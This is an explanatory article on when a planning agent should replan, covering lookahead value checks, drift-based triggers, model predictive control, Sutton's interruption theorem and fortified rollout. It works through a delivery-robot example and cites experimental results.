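# Lookahead checks: when an agent that plans with a model should replan

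## What does an agent rely on when it follows a plan?

A lookahead check is a test that an agent runs on its plan while carrying it out. The agent, which might be a robot, a game-playing program or the controller of a machine, has a model of how the world responds to its actions. It uses the model to pick a sequence of actions with a good predicted result, then starts on the sequence. Partway through, it simulates a few steps ahead from the point it has reached, compares the value it finds with the value it expected from the rest of the plan, and replans if the shortfall is too large. A rule for replanning when some quantity crosses a threshold is called a trigger, and researchers have tried several quantities besides value.

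All such rules assume that the agent has committed to a list of actions, usually because of a single number, the total reward it predicts those actions will bring.

### The predicted value of a plan

Planning research mostly describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which time moves in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the world (for a robot, say, its own position and the positions of nearby objects) and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a positive or negative number, and the world enters a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward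 ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value.

An agent's world model predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. An engineer can write the model by hand, the agent can learn it from recorded experience, or the two approaches can be combined. *RT-HCP* (El Asri, Laiche and colleagues, 2025) used a combined model to control a real pendulum on a rotating arm. The model consisted of textbook equations of motion for a frictionless pendulum and a small neural network that accounted for what the equations leave out, such as friction and the drag of a cable.

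To produce a rollout, the agent runs the model several times in a row. It feeds in the current state and the first action, then feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and so on through the sequence of actions. The number of steps is the horizon. Every prediction after the first starts from another prediction, so errors can build up, and each extra step takes more computation. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) gives these as the two reasons planners usually keep their rollouts short.

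A short rollout may stop well before most of the reward arrives. To fill the hole, many agents use a value function, an estimate of the total future reward from a given state. The agent adds up the rewards it predicts within the horizon and lets the value function stand in for everything after that. For a plan of H steps, the predicted plan value is

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_k \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H)$$

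where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward for step k of the plan (counting from zero), $\hat s_H$ is the predicted state after the last step, and $\hat V$ is the value function. The hats mark estimates. Everything in the formula has one except γ and H, which the designer picks. El Asri and colleagues' controller searches for the action sequence that maximizes a sum of this form.

The running example is a delivery robot in an office building. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and a further 20 for reaching a goal six steps away. There is no discounting (γ = 1), so its plan is worth 20 − 6 = 14. With γ = 0.95, the same plan would be worth about 10.2, because the 20 arrives only with the sixth step.

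Suppose the robot simulates only three steps. The rollout then contributes −3, and a correct value function assigns 17 to the state three steps from the goal, so the total is again 14. If the value function wrongly assigned 22 to that state, the plan's estimated value would be 19, even though all three simulated steps were accurate.

The number also changes as the robot moves. After two uneventful steps, the rest of the plan is worth 20 − 4 = 16, up from 14, because the two steps already taken are no longer subtracted. The robot has to compare anything it then learns about its prospects with 16.

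Some planners have neither rewards nor a value function. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, two published world models that plan from camera images, turn each image into a vector of learned features. Their planners score an action sequence by the distance between its predicted final features and those of a picture of the goal. A smaller distance is better, so the negative of the distance serves as the plan value. It is a much cruder guide than the robot's 14, because an agent can be close to the goal picture without being on course to reach it.

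### Finding a plan: the cross-entropy method

The delivery robot could score each of its few sensible routes, but a robot arm's actions are continuous, so it has endless possible sequences and can't list them all. Many of the experiments on replanning search with the cross-entropy method (CEM) instead. The planner starts with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over action sequences, draws a batch of samples, and scores each one with the model. It then refits the distribution to the best few and draws again (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). After some rounds, the samples cluster around sequences that score well under the model.

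*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings DINO-WM uses on Push-T, a simulated task where a small pusher must move a T-shaped block into a target pose. Each plan consists of 50 numbers. The planner samples 300 plans, keeps 30, and repeats this 30 times, for a total of 9,000 rollouts for each plan it settles on.

At the end, the agent executes the average of the last batch it kept. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, point out that the planner never scores this average. To get a predicted value for its plan that it could check against later, the agent would have to run one more rollout.

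### How the number can mislead

The robot's figure of 14 may have been wrong from the start because its model was wrong. For example, its map might show an open corridor where there has been a locked door for months. Searching more carefully with that model would not have helped.

The search itself can also inflate the chosen plan's score. A planner picks the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate can score highly because the model's errors favour it, so the chosen plan tends to be overrated.

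Or the 14 was correct when the robot made its plan, but somebody left a trolley across the corridor while the robot was on its second step.

In each of these cases, the robot ends up with less than it expected, but the cases differ in what a new rollout can reveal. If the robot's camera has picked up the trolley and the robot has added it to the model, a new rollout runs into the trolley and returns a lower value. The locked door is harder to detect this way because, until the robot sees the door, a new rollout uses the same faulty map as the old one and returns the same overly high value.

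An agent can also fall short of the predicted value because of bad luck. When outcomes depend partly on chance, that value is an average over them, so even an agent with a perfect model and the best possible plan will sometimes get less.

### Blind execution, constant replanning and triggers

The simplest way for an agent to follow a plan is to execute all of it without looking at the results, which engineers call running open loop. Murphy gives a small example of how this can reduce the agent's reward. An agent makes two moves, each either up or down. If it starts with down, it gets 20 whatever it does next. If it starts with up, a fair coin decides which of two states it lands in. In one state, a second up earns 30 and down earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A blind agent expects 15 from either plan that starts with up, so it goes down and gets 20. An agent that plans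 to look after its first move goes up, sees where it has landed, and gets 30 every time. The model is correct, and the blind agent gets 10 less only because it has to fix its second move before seeing the result of its first.

Model predictive control (MPC) is at the other extreme. The agent plans several steps ahead, executes only the first action or the first few, observes the result, and replans from there. This fixes many of the problems with blind execution, but it would not collect the 30 in Murphy's example. The usual form of MPC scores each candidate sequence as if the agent would follow it to the end, ignoring that later observations could change its actions. The agent therefore also starts with down, and by the time it replans, the better branch is out of reach.

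In experiments, MPC does better than blind execution, but by widely varying amounts. Zhang and Li ran JEPA-WM both ways on the same 144 episodes of each task. On PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, following a single plan to the end succeeded in 77.1% of episodes, and replanning after every planner action succeeded in 91.0%. On Push-T the difference was small, 67.4% against 68.1%. Both tests used a large search of 30 rounds with 300 samples each. When Zhang and Li cut the search to 5 rounds of 64 samples, Push-T success was 12.5% with one plan and 36.1% with replanning. So at least some of the benefit of replanning on Push-T comes from giving a weak search more attempts.

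Alrasheed and colleagues tried something similar on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. One version of their planner observed the environment once, then worked from its own predicted states. With five-step rollouts, it succeeded in 23% of episodes, compared with 30% for MPC. With thirty-step rollouts, it succeeded in 36%, compared with 52% for MPC.

How often the agent replans also matters. In another version of the block-pushing task, the controller in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, 16.8 when it replanned every four steps, and 12.9 when it replanned every six. Each replan also included a fresh search, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of looking more often from the benefit of searching more.

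Replanning at every step is still not always the right choice. It takes a lot of computation when the model is a large neural network and each plan needs thousands of rollouts. It also takes time, which matters on a physical machine, though not in a simulator. El Asri and colleagues' pendulum needed a new command every 20 milliseconds, but on that hardware a planner called TD-MPC took 47 milliseconds per plan and another, PETS, took 156, nearly eight control steps. They let both planners send several actions at a time to cover the wait, but PETS still never got the pendulum upright, even though it predicted the pendulum's motion better than TD-MPC did. Replanning at every step can also lead to dithering. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) describes a robot that must move its base, move its arm and then pick up an object. It moves its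 base and replans, and the new plan begins with another base movement. This can go on forever, with the robot finding a valid plan every time and never picking anything up. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a milder form, in which a controller that replanned at every tick kept rewriting the first three steps of its route for negligible gain, although the map was not changing. Even without dithering, dropping a half-finished plan can have drawbacks.

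An agent can avoid both blind execution and constant replanning by keeping its plan for as long as some measurement stays within bounds. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures drift, the difference between the state the agent observes and the state its plan predicted for that step. The agent replans when drift exceeds a tolerance, and the tolerance tightens when drift has been growing or when small actions are having large effects. In tests on a physical robot arm, the main benefit was a cut of more than 80% in the planner's calls to the model, compared with replanning at every step. The arm succeeded in 36 of 50 trials with this rule and 34 without it, a difference well within chance.

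Drift measures how far the agent is from where its plan predicted it would be, not how well it is going to do. If the delivery robot sidesteps a puddle and ends up one square to the left of where it expected, but is still four steps from the goal, it has drifted without losing any value. If it is exactly where its plan predicted after two steps but the trolley is blocking the corridor ahead, its drift is zero even though it can no longer get the 16 it expected. A lookahead check measures value by simulating forward from the robot's present position and comparing the result with that 16.

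## How does a lookahead check decide when to replan?

To run a lookahead check, the agent has to store the actions in its chosen plan, along with the state and reward that its model predicted for each step. Then, at every step t, it does the following.

1. It works out from the stored predictions how much the rest of the plan should still bring, $P_t$.
2. It observes the state it is actually in, $s_t$, and runs the plan's next k actions through the world model from there.
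3. It adds up the rewards in this short rollout and adds the value function's estimate for the state where the rollout ends. The total is $L_t$.
4. It subtracts to get the gap, $G_t = P_t - L_t$. If the gap is above a threshold, it makes a new plan from $s_t$. Otherwise it executes the next action and returns to item 1.

For a plan of H steps, the two totals are

$$P_t = \sum_{j=t}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, \hat r_j + \gamma^{H-t}\, \hat V(\hat s_H), \qquad L_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{i}\, \tilde r_{t+i} + \gamma^{k}\, \hat V(\tilde s_{t+k}).$$

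The hats on r and s mark predictions stored with the plan, and the tildes mark predictions from the new rollout, which starts from the observed state. When fewer than k steps of the plan remain, the rollout stops at the end of the plan.

Only a shortfall triggers replanning. If the agent's prospects have improved, the gap is negative and the agent continues with its plan. The check also takes little compute because it uses one short rollout, whereas a search like DINO-WM's uses thousands.

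The delivery robot has taken two of its six steps, so $P_2 = 16$. With k = 2, the rollout has a total reward of −2 and ends two steps from the goal, where a correct value function assigns 20 − 2 = 18. The lookahead gives −2 + 18 = 16, and the gap is 0. If the robot sees a closed door just short of the goal, and the way round takes ten steps from the end of the rollout, the value there falls from 18 to 10. The lookahead then gives −2 + 10 = 8, and the gap is 8. If the robot can't see the door yet because it is round a corner, the value stays at 18 and the gap is 0.

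The gap of 8 understates the loss from following the plan, because the 10 is an estimate of what the robot would collect if it acted sensibly from that point on and took the detour. The plan instead takes it straight into the door. The example also needs a value function that takes doors into account. If the value function depended only on the robot's position, it would return 18 with the door shut, and the gap would be 0 until the robot's rollouts were long enough to run into the door.

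### Old disagreement and new information

A gap of 8 doesn't have to mean that anything has happened since the agent made its plan. To see why, let $\hat L_t$ be the result of the same k-step lookahead started from the state the plan predicted for step t, $\hat s_t$, instead of the state the agent observes. Adding and subtracting it splits the gap in two:

$$G_t = \underbrace{(P_t - \hat L_t)}_{\text{present at planning time}} + \underbrace{(\hat L_t - L_t)}_{\text{caused by drift}}$$

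With a deterministic model, the rollout behind $\hat L_t$ retraces the plan. Its k rewards are the same as the next k rewards in $P_t$, so they cancel, which leaves

$$P_t - \hat L_t = \gamma^k \left( P_{t+k} - \hat V(\hat s_{t+k}) \right).$$

Both terms in the bracket estimate the value of the same future state. The agent gets $P_{t+k}$ by following the plan to its end and $\hat V(\hat s_{t+k})$ by applying the value function directly to that state. It could have compared the two estimates before taking any steps.

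Suppose the robot's value function is too low by 5 everywhere short of the goal. The state two steps from the goal then gets 13 instead of 18, the lookahead gives 11, and the gap is 5, although the robot is on course and the door is open. With a threshold of 4, the robot replans. If it again simulates the whole route, it finds the same plan and is likely to get the same gap at the next check. A value function that is too high by 5 can instead keep the robot from replanning when it should. With the door closed, the value function returns 15 instead of 10, the lookahead gives 13, and the gap is only 3, which is below the threshold. The drift part is still 8, but the planning-time part is −5 and cancels most of it.

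The agent can avoid both errors by subtracting the planning-time part, since it already has the numbers. It should still keep that part, because a large value means that two estimates of the same state disagree, so at least one is wrong. Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement as a sign of what an agent doesn't know.

The drift part is zero when the observed state equals the predicted one and the agent has changed neither its model nor its value function since planning. If the value function also agrees with the plan, so that $\hat V(\hat s_{t+k}) = P_{t+k}$, the planning-time part is zero too. With a deterministic model, the new rollout then repeats the old one exactly, so the gap is zero for every k and the agent learns nothing from the rollout.

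This argument holds even if the model is wrong, so the robot with the outdated map will pass every check until it sees the locked door. A longer rollout doesn't help. If it runs to the end of the plan, both calculations finish in the same state with the same value, so there is no gap even if the value function is inconsistent.

The split works only if "state" includes everything the robot has observed. When the robot sees a door for the first time, its observed state differs from the predicted one, even if it is exactly at its predicted position. Triggers that measure drift by position alone don't detect that difference.

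Control engineers make a related distinction between event-triggered and self-triggered rules. As Zhang and colleagues explain, an event-triggered rule recomputes the control when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, while a self-triggered rule uses the model to set the next recomputation time in advance. A self-triggered rule could use the planning-time part of the gap, but the drift part requires a new observation.

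Some of these engineers' rules also use value, expressed as its negative, cost. *Self-triggered Model Predictive Control for Nonlinear Input-Affine Dynamical Systems* (2016) schedules the next recomputation by testing whether the optimal cost is still guaranteed to fall. The guarantee relies on a constant that limits how fast the cost can change as the state changes. In *Event-Triggered Intermittent Sampling for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Hashimoto, Adachi and Dimarogonas (2017) note that such constants can make a trigger too conservative, and their own trigger doesn't use the optimal cost in this way. A lookahead check doesn't use such a constant, but it also provides no guarantee.

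### Noise and the choice of threshold

In practice the gap is rarely exactly zero. The model may draw its predictions at random, the sensors may be slightly off, or the wheels may slip. Suppose that when nothing is wrong, the robot's gap follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 3 is then 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 6.7% of checks exceed it. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

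$$1 - (1 - 0.067)^{20} \approx 0.75.$$

Raising the threshold to 6 cuts this to about 3%, but the robot then misses more real losses. With the same noise, the figures are:

| Threshold | False alarm in one check | At least one in 20 checks | One check catches a loss of 4 | One check catches a loss of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7% | 75% | 69% | 99% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 37% | 50% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 3% | 16% | 84% |

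The high threshold is clearly better for the closed door, which causes a loss of 8. The loss also persists, so the robot has more than one chance to notice it, and two independent checks with a threshold of 6 would detect it 97% of the time. A loss of 4 is much harder to detect.

If the noise comes from the model's own random draws, the robot can average several rollouts. Averaging four lowers the standard deviation from 2 to 1. A threshold of 3 then gives as few false alarms as a threshold of 6 did with one rollout, and it catches a loss of 4 in 84% of checks instead of 16%. Averaging doesn't reduce sensor error, because all four rollouts start from the same wrong state. The robot can also wait for two alarms in a row before replanning. This lowers the 75% chance of replanning needlessly to about 8%, but the robot reacts one step later.

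The 75% figure assumes that the checks are independent, which is rarely true. Consecutive rollouts overlap heavily, so their errors tend to persist from one check to the next. False alarms then come in clusters, and the chance of getting through all 20 checks without one is higher than it would be if the checks were independent.

At the least, a false alarm makes the agent run a search it didn't need. *Should I Replan?* (2026) examined the other effects of replanning in multi-agent path finding, where a planner routes many agents across one map without collisions. An unexpected moving obstacle increased the agents' combined travel time by 5.6% on average, and by more than 20% in the worst 5% of runs. Replanning at a random moment did not significantly improve the average, even though there was an obstacle to plan around. In rare cases it made things worse, because the obstacle could disrupt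 the new plan more than the old one, or because the new plan couldn't start until some agents had finished what they were doing. A false alarm caused by noise also triggers replanning at a more or less random moment, so it probably brings little benefit on average and some risk.

A designer can limit this risk without changing the threshold. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes BRACE, a controller that sits between the triggers and the planner and can ignore an alarm. It enforces a minimum number of steps between calls to the planner and keeps each new plan for a minimum number of steps. This stops a burst of false alarms from causing a burst of new plans, but it also delays the response to a real alarm that comes just after a false one.

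### What other triggers measure

Many replanning triggers don't use value. The simplest compare drift with a fixed tolerance, whereas Cheng and colleagues adapt theirs during execution. The evaluation in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) uses a fixed tolerance. The agent follows a series of waypoints and replans when it is too far from the current one or has used up enough of them. In most of the test environments, it can replan at most ten times.

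*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) makes the drift check more selective. Its agent, EMPA, learns the rules of simple Atari-style video games as a short program, which it uses as its world model. After each action, EMPA compares the screen with its prediction. It replans if its own position differs from the prediction, or if a dangerous object within three squares of it is not in the predicted position. It ignores all other mismatches. Tsividis and colleagues say that a larger radius would work as well but would cause more replanning.

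This rule roughly estimates, with little computation, whether the plan's value has changed. An enemy that turns up two squares away probably changes what the plan is worth, and a harmless object on the far side of the screen probably doesn't. The rule can still trigger unnecessary replanning or miss a change that matters. EMPA replans if it ends up one square off course, even when the plan is worth just as much, but keeps going if a harmless box slides across its route ten squares ahead.

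The rule also depends on a good model. An agent that plans before it understands how objects move will see its predictions fail at once and replan constantly. EMPA therefore watches for 15 steps at the start of a new game, and for 5 at the start of each new level, before it tries to move. On 79 of 90 games, its learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. This result is little evidence about the rule itself, because the experiments tested EMPA without parts of its exploration and search, but not without the rule.

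*Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring how plausible the plan still looks. This trigger is meant to also react when an agent arrives at a door exactly as planned and finds it locked. The planner is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise added to recorded trajectories. It makes a plan by starting from random numbers and removing noise over many passes.

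The agent uses the same network to decide when to replan. After each action, it replaces the predicted state in the plan with the one it observed, adds a little noise to the whole sequence, and measures how well the network can restore it. The network was trained on successful trajectories, so it restores feasible plans better than infeasible ones. The agent uses this measurement to estimate the plan's likelihood, then compares the estimate with two thresholds. If the estimate is below only the higher threshold, the agent repairs the old plan by adding noise and removing it again. If it is below both, the agent plans from scratch. In the maze tests, a repair took 80 passes and a new plan took 256.

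Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, giving each the same total number of passes. The likelihood trigger scored higher than a trigger based on the distance between observed and planned states, and both beat replanning at fixed intervals. With a small amount of added noise, the likelihood measure clearly separated feasible maze plans from infeasible ones, but with four times as many noising steps, it no longer detected the infeasible ones at all. They also found that it missed some planning failures, and they suggest combining it with other signals.

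A plan's likelihood can be a poor guide to its value. The delivery robot's ten-step detour is an ordinary route, so a likelihood trigger would not reject it even if a shorter way opened up. An unusual shortcut might be worth 16 even though it looks unlikely.

Another check compares costs, but only those the agent has already incurred. Mohamed, Chakravorty and Shell (2020), in *Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty*, simulated a car-like robot with a feedback controller that steered it back towards its planned path. The robot replanned when its cost so far was more than 2% above the planned cost up to that point. With random errors in its motor commands set at 10% of the largest command, the robot did as well as under MPC even with a looser threshold, except at very short horizons. At 70%, it came close to MPC only with a strict threshold.

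This trigger depends only on the steps already taken. If one of the delivery robot's first two steps costs 2 instead of 1, the robot is 50% over budget and replans, although the rest of its route is still worth 16. If it sees the closed door after two normal steps, it is exactly on budget and continues. With a lookahead check, the robot would keep its plan in the first case and replan in the second.

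None of these rules helps with a door the robot can't see, unless the robot has another way to learn whether it's open. In classical planning, each action has preconditions, facts that must hold for it to work, such as "the door is open". *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) notes that an agent that monitors preconditions can often replan long before it reaches the step that needs them. If the building had door sensors, the robot could check the one on this door before setting off. Monitoring uses resources, so the paper's method weighs that use against the value of the information, which depends partly on how good the best alternative plan would be at that point.

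### Tests of the value comparison

Nobody appears to have published a test of exactly this rule, with k simulated steps from the observed state and a value function at the end. The nearest direct test comes from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion*. Their planner is also a diffusion model, but it works out the near future in detail and leaves the later steps vague. At each step, the agent sharpens the old plan with a few more passes instead of making a new one. It starts afresh only when this quantity exceeds a threshold:

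$$C = J(\tau_t) - r_t - \gamma\, J(\tau_{t+1})$$

Here $J$ is a trained network that estimates the total reward from a plan, $\tau_t$ is the plan before the step, $r_t$ is the reward the agent actually received, and $\tau_{t+1}$ is the plan after the update. If the delivery robot's first step goes as planned, C is 14 + 1 − 15 = 0. If the robot sees the closed door after that step and $J$ estimates a total reward of only 7 for the updated plan, C is 14 + 1 − 7 = 8.

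Guo and colleagues compared this value trigger with one based on drift, using Hopper and three training datasets of different quality. They tried a range of thresholds for each trigger and recorded how often the agent replanned. The value trigger scored higher on all three datasets, and its score depended less on how often the agent replanned. It also did better than replanning at fixed intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps.

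This is good evidence that value can be a better signal than drift, but C differs from the gap in three ways. First, C includes the reward from the step just taken, so one unlucky step can trigger it even if the agent's prospects haven't changed. Second, the agent scores its plan after updating it, so a high C means that the low-compute update wasn't enough, whereas a lookahead check scores the old actions unchanged. Third, C comes from one real step and a learned score for the whole plan, with no simulated steps, so the results can't show whether a rollout would help.

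An older line of work does re-evaluate the plan from the observed state, and it reports counts of false alarms. In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) have the planner save the alternatives it was still considering when its search ended. When something unexpected happens, the agent recalculates the cost of its plan and of each saved alternative, and it replans if an alternative now appears to have a lower cost. For an unfinished alternative, the total includes an estimate of the remaining cost, which serves the same purpose as the value function at the end of a rollout.

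The method was tested on shopping problems in which an agent drives between markets to buy goods, changing one fact at a time, such as a price. In 1,785 of 2,574 cases, the method showed that the plan was still optimal. In 105, the plan no longer worked. The method flagged the other 684 as possibly no longer optimal, but a full replan found that the old plan was still the best in 340 of them, about half. These false alarms came from the cost estimates for unfinished alternatives, not from noise. The estimates can be too low, which makes an alternative look cheaper than it is. They are never too high, so the agent never keeps a plan that has stopped being optimal, provided that its model and its observation are correct. The check was also about 209 times faster than replanning on average.

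Fritz and McIlraith's agent compares its plan with other plans, whereas a lookahead check compares the plan's expected cost with an earlier forecast. Suppose an agent using a lookahead check is driving to a nearby, expensive market when its order doubles. The trip will now cost more than forecast, so there is a gap between the two whether or not a cheaper market further away has become the better choice. If the distant market cuts its prices instead, the current plan's cost doesn't change. The gap is 0, so the agent keeps driving to the nearby market even though the distant one is now a better deal.

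*Monitoring Policy Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes. The agent keeps its whole search tree, with rewards along the branches and value estimates at the tips. When it reaches an unexpected state, it recalculates the affected rewards and estimates and carries the results back to the root. It therefore looks ahead over every action the planner considered, not only the planned one, and can switch to whichever now scores best without needing a threshold.

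## When is an agent better off dropping its plan?

As the shopping example showed, a fall in a plan's value is a reason to drop it only if something better is available. Suppose the delivery robot is four steps from its goal when it sees a crowd in the corridor ahead. Each remaining step will now cost 3 instead of 1, so the rest of the plan is worth 20 − 12 = 8 instead of 16, a gap of 8. If another route takes nine steps, it is worth 11, and the robot should switch. If the only other route takes fourteen steps, it is worth 6, and the robot should push through the crowd.

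### The interruption theorem

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved a general result about when an agent that chooses among options should stop the one it is following. An option is a ready-made way of behaving, such as walking to the lift, together with a rule for when it ends. A fixed plan is an option that ends when its list of actions runs out.

Planning with options saves work because the agent searches over a few large steps instead of many small ones. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that a model of whole options also needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time, so errors have less chance to build up. But options are rigid. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

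Whenever an option ends, the agent's policy, μ, picks the next one. Partway through option o, in state s, the agent can compare two values. Q(s, o) is the total reward it can expect if it runs o to the end and then follows μ. V(s) is what it can expect if it stops now and lets μ choose. The interruption rule is to stop whenever

$$Q(s,o) < V(s).$$

Sutton and colleagues proved that, from every state, an agent using this rule does at least as well on average as one that runs each option to its end. From any state where it has some chance of stopping early, it does strictly better. The result holds even if the agent passes up some opportunities to stop, so it can ignore states where it hasn't worked out the values.

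The proof begins by allowing early stops in the current option only. Say the robot meets the crowd on half its trips, always after two steps, and μ would then choose the nine-step route. On the other trips nothing changes. On the crowded trips the robot gets 11 instead of 8, so from that point on it averages (16 + 11)/2 = 13.5 instead of (16 + 8)/2 = 12. In general, the gain is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{stop}}\;\gamma^{k}\,\bigl(V(s_k)-Q(s_k,o)\bigr)\right] \;\ge\; 0,$$

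where the first factor is 1 if the agent stops early and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of steps it takes before stopping. The gain can't be negative, because the agent stops only where V is greater than Q.

So far, the agent can stop early only once, and it runs every later option to the end. After that stop it chooses a new option, so the same argument shows that letting it stop the new one early can't hurt either. Repeating the argument extends this to every later option.

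The interruption rule can help even when nothing goes wrong. In Sutton and colleagues' main example, an agent crosses a flat space in tiny steps, using seven controllers that each head straight for a different landmark. If it runs every controller until it reaches the landmark, the trip takes at least 600 steps. With the rule, it turns towards the next landmark as soon as switching is worth more than continuing, which cuts the corners and shortens the trip to 474 steps, compared with 425 for the shortest possible route. The rule adds almost no computation, because the agent already worked out the values when it chose its controllers. A lookahead check would not have helped here, because the agent's prospects never fall below its forecast.

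*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extended the rule to tasks that never end, where the agent tries to maximize its average reward per step.

### When the values are only estimates

The theorem requires Q and V to be the exact values of μ, and μ to stay the same. An agent that is still learning meets neither condition. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives a small example in which the rule makes a mistake permanent when these conditions fail.

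The agent chooses repeatedly between two options, each with two actions. Each action in the good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so the option's value is 3/4 per step. Each action in the bad option always gives 1/2. The agent first tries every action once, starting with the good option. With probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, both of the good option's actions give 0, and the agent estimates that option's value at 0. It then tries the bad option and correctly estimates its value at 1/2.

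The interruption rule keeps the agent from recovering from bad luck like this. When the agent chooses an option, it adds a bonus to the estimates of actions it has rarely tried, so the good option eventually ranks highest. But the interruption rule uses the estimates without the bonus. Each time the good option ranks highest with the bonus, the agent still compares 1/2 for continuing with 0 for switching, and continues. It never tries the good option again, so nothing corrects the estimate of 0. The delivery robot could make the same mistake with a back staircase that happened to be blocked on its first two visits.

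The agent loses 1/4 per step on these unlucky runs. Averaged over all runs, its loss after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64, or about 15,600 after a million steps. An agent that chooses again at every step loses at most about 890 over the same period.

Adding the bonus to the rule's estimates would fix the problem, but it would also remove all commitment, because the agent would choose again at every step. The current option could never score higher than the best available one, and in Liu and Jing's version of the rule, the agent stops its current option even when the two tie.

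An agent can also get lucky by sticking with its current option. Liu and Jing describe a case where the current option always gives a reward of 1 and the other never gives any, so the rule keeps the agent from wasting steps on further tries.

Liu and Jing found similarly mixed results with option-critic, an algorithm that learns both its options and when to stop them. The agent had to reach a doorway in a small grid of four rooms, in five versions that differed in how randomly it moved. Late in training, agents with two options took 12% to 24% fewer steps with learned stopping than when they had to choose afresh at every step, but agents with eight options took 11% to 37% more. Liu and Jing suggest that an agent with eight options has more exploring to do, so there is more exploration for the stopping rule to block. This fits their finding that, in a shortest-path version of the task, there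 was no clear difference between the two methods at any number of options when the trained agents were tested with learning switched off.

Errors can also make an agent switch too readily. Suppose the robot's current route is really worth 16 and five others are each worth 15, but each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the five estimates will average about 17.3, so more often than not the robot will leave the best route for a worse one.

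### Keeping the best plan so far

A planner can mistakenly drop a good plan even in problems where chance plays no part. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (Bertsekas, 2020) describes how this happens and how to prevent it.

The basic algorithm uses a heuristic, a quick method that can complete any partial plan. At each step, the algorithm tries every possible next action, completes the plan with the heuristic, and adds up the cost. It then takes the action with the lowest total.

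The outcome can be worse than the heuristic's first plan. Suppose the heuristic first finds the robot's six-step route, which begins with a step north. If the heuristic runs again after that step, it finds a longer way to finish, for a total of nine steps. After a step east, it finds a way to finish in eight steps overall. The algorithm chooses the lower total and goes east, so the robot may well take eight steps when it already had a plan for six.

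This can't happen with a consistent heuristic, one that returns the rest of its original plan when it is rerun partway through. For other heuristics, Bertsekas proposes fortified rollout, which stores the best complete plan found so far and follows it until lookahead finds another that is at least as good. The robot keeps its six-step plan because neither alternative is as good. The stored plan never gets worse, so the robot takes at most six steps.

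The same precaution would make sense with CEM, which draws new random samples for every search and can return a worse plan than the one the agent is following. The agent could score the rest of its old plan alongside the new samples and keep it if it scores best.

But the guarantee applies only to costs as the model computes them. The robot with the outdated map still keeps its route through the locked door. If the map shows a shortcut that doesn't exist, fortified rollout will drop a good plan to take it. The guarantee also requires every action to lead where the model predicts, so that the stored plan always continues from the agent's actual state. If an action led somewhere else, the agent would have to recalculate the plan's cost from its new state, as Fritz and McIlraith's agent does.

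### Thinking takes time

The interruption theorem and fortified rollout both treat reconsidering as free. In reality it takes time, and the world may change in the meantime.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, the bold agents kept heading for holes that had already disappeared, and the cautious agents did better.

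If the world changes fast enough, a plan can be out of date before the agent finishes searching for it. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, give the example of a food delivery robot that can take a ten-minute road or a twenty-minute one. A freight train blocks the fast road from 3:20 to 3:40. Suppose the meal is ready at 3:18 and each search takes three minutes. If the robot plans as though it will leave immediately, it picks the fast road, but it finishes planning at 3:21, when the train is already blocking that road. It searches again, picks the slow road, sets off at 3:24 and arrives at 3:44.

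They address this by computing the best plan for every possible start time in advance, for instance while the chef is still cooking. The robot then looks up the plan for 3:18, leaves at once and arrives at 3:28. For general problems where travel times vary with the time of day, the number of plans to store can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the map. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by considering only problems where each place or action is either open or closed at a given moment. They proved that the storage then grows at most in proportion to the size of the problem.

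In tests on grids with moving obstacles, agents that relied on replanning often failed on the difficult problems, whereas an agent with a plan for every start time could quickly look up the best one. This method requires the agent to know every obstacle's future movements, so it can handle delays but not unexpected obstacles, such as a train that isn't in the timetable.

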